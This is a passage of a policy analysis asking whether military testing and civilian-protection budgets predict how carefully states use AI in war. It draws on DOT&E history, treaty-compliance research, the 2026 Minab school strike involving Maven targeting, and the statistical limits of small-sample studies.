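The objection is right about the Senate committee's clause on DOT&E, for which the budget would be better evidence than the law. The clause would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon has asked to cut the office's funding by two thirds. The office already has nearly four programs for each civilian position, and would have about five if the clause added 50 autonomous systems. With that staff, it could probably do little more than read the services' own test reports.

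The objection fails for the same bill's ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, because officers can obey it without new testers, and breaking it would mean building a system that the law forbids. It also fails for waivers. If the Barrier Removal Board could excuse a drone from realistic trials, a fully staffed test office would have nothing to evaluate, yet its budget would look adequate. So although a small testing budget can show that officials aren't carrying out a testing rule properly, a large one can't show that they apply it.

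The House is considering two remedies for the test office. A December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section titled "Deputy Directors of Operational Test and Evaluation; availability of annual reports". Replacing the senior deputies the office lost in 2025 would add a few salaries to the budget, while restoring the public links to its reports would cost almost nothing.

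## Have budgets predicted how weapons and states behave later?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether spending on the safety of military AI predicts how carefully states use it. The closest evidence comes from older weapons, research on treaties, and the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used AI in that war to help choose thousands of targets.

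### What testing has caught and missed

Operational testing costs about 1 percent of what it costs to acquire a weapon, according to Michael Gilmore, who ran DOT&E from 2009 to 2017. The office's studies in those years also found that faults discovered in tests delayed programs far more often than the tests did, though the office had an interest in that conclusion. Testing tends to take a higher percentage in small programs, and in missile programs because each firing uses up a missile. A program that spends 2 percent on testing is therefore not necessarily more careful than one that spends 1 percent.

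Two failures led Congress to create DOT&E, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, and neither was mainly about the size of a test budget. M16 rifles jammed in Vietnam partly because the Army had switched to a different gunpowder after the rifle's original tests. Engineers who update a drone's target-finding software after its trials take the same risk. Tests of the other weapon, the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, were useful because the defense secretary acted on the poor results and canceled the gun in 1985, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

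During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a report published in 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed poor identification of friendly aircraft, crews who knew too little about what was flying around them, and a system that worked too automatically. The identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. An outsider who checked the budget for those exercises would not have seen the problem.

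The Patriot case also shows how hard it is to test for rare errors. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missile attacks. The task force estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate was likely to kill someone. To be 95 percent confident that an error occurs less than once in a million chances, testers need about three million error-free trials. No air force could fly that many. Simulations could provide them, but the results would mean little if the simulated conditions did not resemble real ones.

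These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often weapons fail after little testing. A fair sample would include weapons that did well with little testing and weapons that failed despite a lot of it, such as the KC-46 tanker. Forecasts made in advance are better evidence. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut DOT&E's staff in 2025, Responsible Statecraft's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* predicted that the cost of faulty weapons would eventually far exceed the $300 million saved. It is too early to judge that forecast because many of the weapons the office stopped overseeing have yet to see combat.

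### What treaties show about promises

Researchers who study treaties have asked how well a government's promises predict its later conduct. Oona Hathaway's 2002 study *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* compared 166 countries over nearly 40 years on matters such as torture, genocide and fair trials. Countries that had ratified human rights treaties did not generally behave better than similar countries that hadn't, and in some cases they behaved worse. Full democracies were a partial exception. Hathaway suggested that governments earn praise for ratifying whether or not they change anything, and that where nobody enforces the treaty, this praise may reduce the pressure to improve.

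Two other legal scholars, Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks, objected that treaties may also bring more monitoring, which exposes more abuses and makes a country's record look worse. The same problem would affect any study of military AI. A state that investigates its drones' mistakes will record more of them than one that doesn't.

States mostly keep their agreements, but the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this is often because the agreements require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. By this measure, a promise of "appropriate" testing is shallow, because almost any state could keep it without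 testing more.

Even when signatories behave better, the promise may not be the reason. Beth Simmons found that countries that accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein later argued that most of the difference existed before they signed, because countries already likely to comply were the ones that accepted the rule. Such a promise is still useful to a forecaster, who only needs to know which states will behave well.

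None of these studies includes in its model how much a government spends on keeping its promise. Wade Cole's *Mind the Gap* (2015) comes closest, finding that human rights commitments were associated with better practice mainly where the state had an effective bureaucracy. This suggests that a promise is more informative when the state has the means to keep it, but an effective bureaucracy requires much more than funding.

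### The strike on a school in Minab

The Iran war is the best-documented case of a state using AI to choose targets on a large scale. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone feeds and intelligence reports and can suggest targets. After a month the total was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

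On the first day, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media put it at 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

In April, investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. The Associated Press (2026) cited an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026).

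Public accounts mostly agree that the target data was out of date. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary inquiry found Central Command had used old Defense Intelligence Agency data that listed the school as a military target. The building had once been part of a neighboring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but by 2016 a fence separated the two.

An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that wasn't connected to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. GAO flagged problems with it in 2020, and its replacement is years late, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation.

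Whether AI contributed to the strike is disputed. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they considered an ordinary human error. Albergotti (2026) also blamed people in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former officers said the base was probably on a list of fixed targets analysts had compiled over decades, whereas the Pentagon's AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

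Bloomberg's sources blamed AI more for the strike on the Iranian school. According to Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter summary of the Bloomberg investigation, investigators said that personnel had relied too much on Maven, which cut hours of targeting work to minutes, and that some at Central Command had expected the software to flag stale intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's role in the strike as unclear.

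Both accounts could be right. People supplied the wrong information, and Maven may have helped them act on it faster than anyone could check it. American forces have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1999 they bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of old maps and a faulty CIA assessment. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was "spread thin". Minab is therefore better evidence about how carefully the United States checked its targets than about whether AI makes war more dangerous.

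### Would a budget have warned of Minab?

The table lists the main causes that officials and journalists have suggested.

| Suggested cause | Strength of the evidence | Would a budget have shown it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The target database was out of date | Strong, from several news investigations and the preliminary inquiry | Hardly; a GAO audit gave better warning |
| Commanders bypassed warnings to recheck the targets | Moderate; CNN had three unnamed sources | No |
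| The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff | Strong for the cuts, weak for their effect on this strike | Yes, for anyone who knew which program to watch |
| Personnel relied too much on Maven | Disputed | No, because software budgets don't show how people use the software |

Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings to avoid delaying the target lists, according to Common Dreams' summary of the CNN report. Paying for more analysts would not have helped much if commanders were unwilling to wait for their work.

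The Pentagon's civilian-protection program is the strongest case for watching budgets. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm, and in 2023 it opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Army ran on about $7 million a year, according to *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025). In early 2025 Pentagon leaders moved to close the whole program, the Daily Herald reported. Central Command asked to keep its full civilian-harm staff of 16, according to a ProPublica investigation carried by The Advocate.

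By the end of September 2025, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had nine people, down from about 40 in January. The Pentagon had also cut the 2026 budgets for reducing civilian harm across the department, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reported that Central Command's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one. Bloomberg found that no civilian-harm official had reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

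The budget cut to this program came before the harm, so an outsider who followed the program would have had several months' warning that American targeting was becoming less careful. As at DOT&E, the cut followed a policy decision. One command told the DoD Inspector General (2026) that it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. That May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the center, according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026).

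The warning would have been easy to miss. The center's $7 million was about 2 percent of DOT&E's 2025 funding. The money mainly paid for training and advising, so it would probably not appear among research lines, and a search for AI would not find it. Among the lines that an analyst of AI safety would have watched, the three shared test lines more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, and DOT&E's appropriation fell by only 4 percent. Those figures would have suggested that the Pentagon was becoming more careful just before Minab.

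Yet some of the center's work did involve AI. It had been building a layer of civilian data for targeting staff to use in Maven, along with an AI assistant to help validate such data. The Department of War says the assistant cut one unit's validation time by 97 percent in an exercise. This work might have helped at Minab, but only if the data included the school. Larry Lewis, who advised the Pentagon and the State Department on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces seldom request such tools and so go without them.

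It is uncertain whether the full program would have prevented the strike. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm in general. But the analyst's note had already gone astray in 2019, and the Pentagon's inspector general found that the plan had suffered from hiring delays and weak oversight even before the cuts.

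Time was also short. If a reviewer needed 30 minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day would finish in five days, and one person would need 50. The team of ten could have finished before the war began if the list had been compiled over years, but not if commanders were still changing it in the last few days.

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. It can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, but it still can't correct the official databases. Pentagon leaders also made Maven a "program of record" in March 2026, a status meant to secure its funding, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article in Foreign Policy In Focus. An analyst who ignored the order of events would see only that safety spending and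 accidents rose together.

### What a fair test would need

A researcher would first have to choose outcomes that a government can't make look better by firing its investigators. The few people left at the civilian-protection center may not investigate major incidents such as Minab, according to officials quoted by Turse (2026) in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*. Independent monitors' counts of civilian deaths would be a better measure than official investigations, as would records that exist whether or not anyone is hurt, such as the share of AI weapons that reach units before operational testing ends.

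Accident counts also need to be adjusted for how many strikes each state launches. If two states each have a one in a thousand chance of making a grave mistake in any strike, the one that launches 100 strikes has a 90 percent chance of making none, while the one that launches 13,000 will almost certainly make several. Researchers should compare mistakes per 1,000 strikes and leave out states that have hardly used AI in combat, a group that includes most of the states that have endorsed principles on military AI.

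Researchers also need to decide in advance how long after the spending to measure outcomes. The civilian-protection cuts preceded Minab by less than a year, while the neglected database had been a known problem for at least five years. A reasonable test would compare the money obligated in one year with outcomes over the next three, and control for accidents in the year before the spending, so that spending prompted by an accident does not count as a prediction.

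Wealth, the size of the arsenal, the pace of fighting, the strength of courts and the press, and a change of leaders could each affect both budgets and conduct. For example, the same US defense secretary cut DOT&E's staff, oversaw the cuts to civilian protection and told the armed forces to accept more risk to move faster. If American conduct gets worse, researchers can't separate the effect of the budget from the effect of the leaders by studying the United States alone.

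The biggest obstacle is the number of states. A correlation measures how closely two things move together, from −1 to 1, and the usual 5 percent test asks whether chance alone would often produce one as strong. For n states, the correlation must exceed

t / √(t² + n − 2),

where t comes from a standard statistical table. With ten states t is 2.306, so the correlation must exceed 0.63. The table below also gives the chance that a study would pass the test if the true correlation were 0.4, which would be a useful link by the standards of social science.

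| Number of states | Correlation needed to pass | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | About 10 percent |
| 10 | 0.63 | About 21 percent |
| 20 | 0.44 | About 43 percent |
| 50 | 0.28 | About 83 percent |

With ten states, a study would miss a real link of this size about four times out of five. Controlling for wealth, the pace of fighting and press freedom would raise the threshold for significance from 0.63 to about 0.75. If the study found a correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, a range that includes zero. A researcher who tested the request, the appropriation and the obligation at three different delays would run nine tests. If these were independent, at least one would pass by chance 37 percent of the time, even with no real link.

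It is even harder to show that budgets add information to promises. In the earlier invented example, 70 percent of careful states and 40 percent of careless ones had a high safety share. A forecaster who uses the budget has an average squared error of 0.227, slightly smaller than the 0.250 of one who always answers 50 percent. In a sample of ten states, the forecaster with the budget would still do worse than the other about a quarter of the time.

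Even ten states is optimistic, since only the United States, of the governments examined here, publishes enough to calculate a safety share.

Weapons programs inside one country would make a much larger sample. DOT&E had 251 programs on its list for operational testing in May 2025 and had dropped about 100 of them by the end of July. With 200 programs, a correlation would need to exceed only 0.14 to be statistically significant, and a study would detect a true correlation of 0.2 about four times out of five. A researcher could use existing records, including DOT&E's archived annual reports, to compare each program's spending on tests with the faults that appeared after fielding, and then check whether the dropped programs developed more faults than those that stayed on the list. However, the dropped programs may have been simpler or nearly finished, and fewer inspectors will be looking for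 their faults. The study would also measure only how well spending on testing predicts the performance of American weapons, most of which do not depend on AI, so it could not settle how states will use AI in war.
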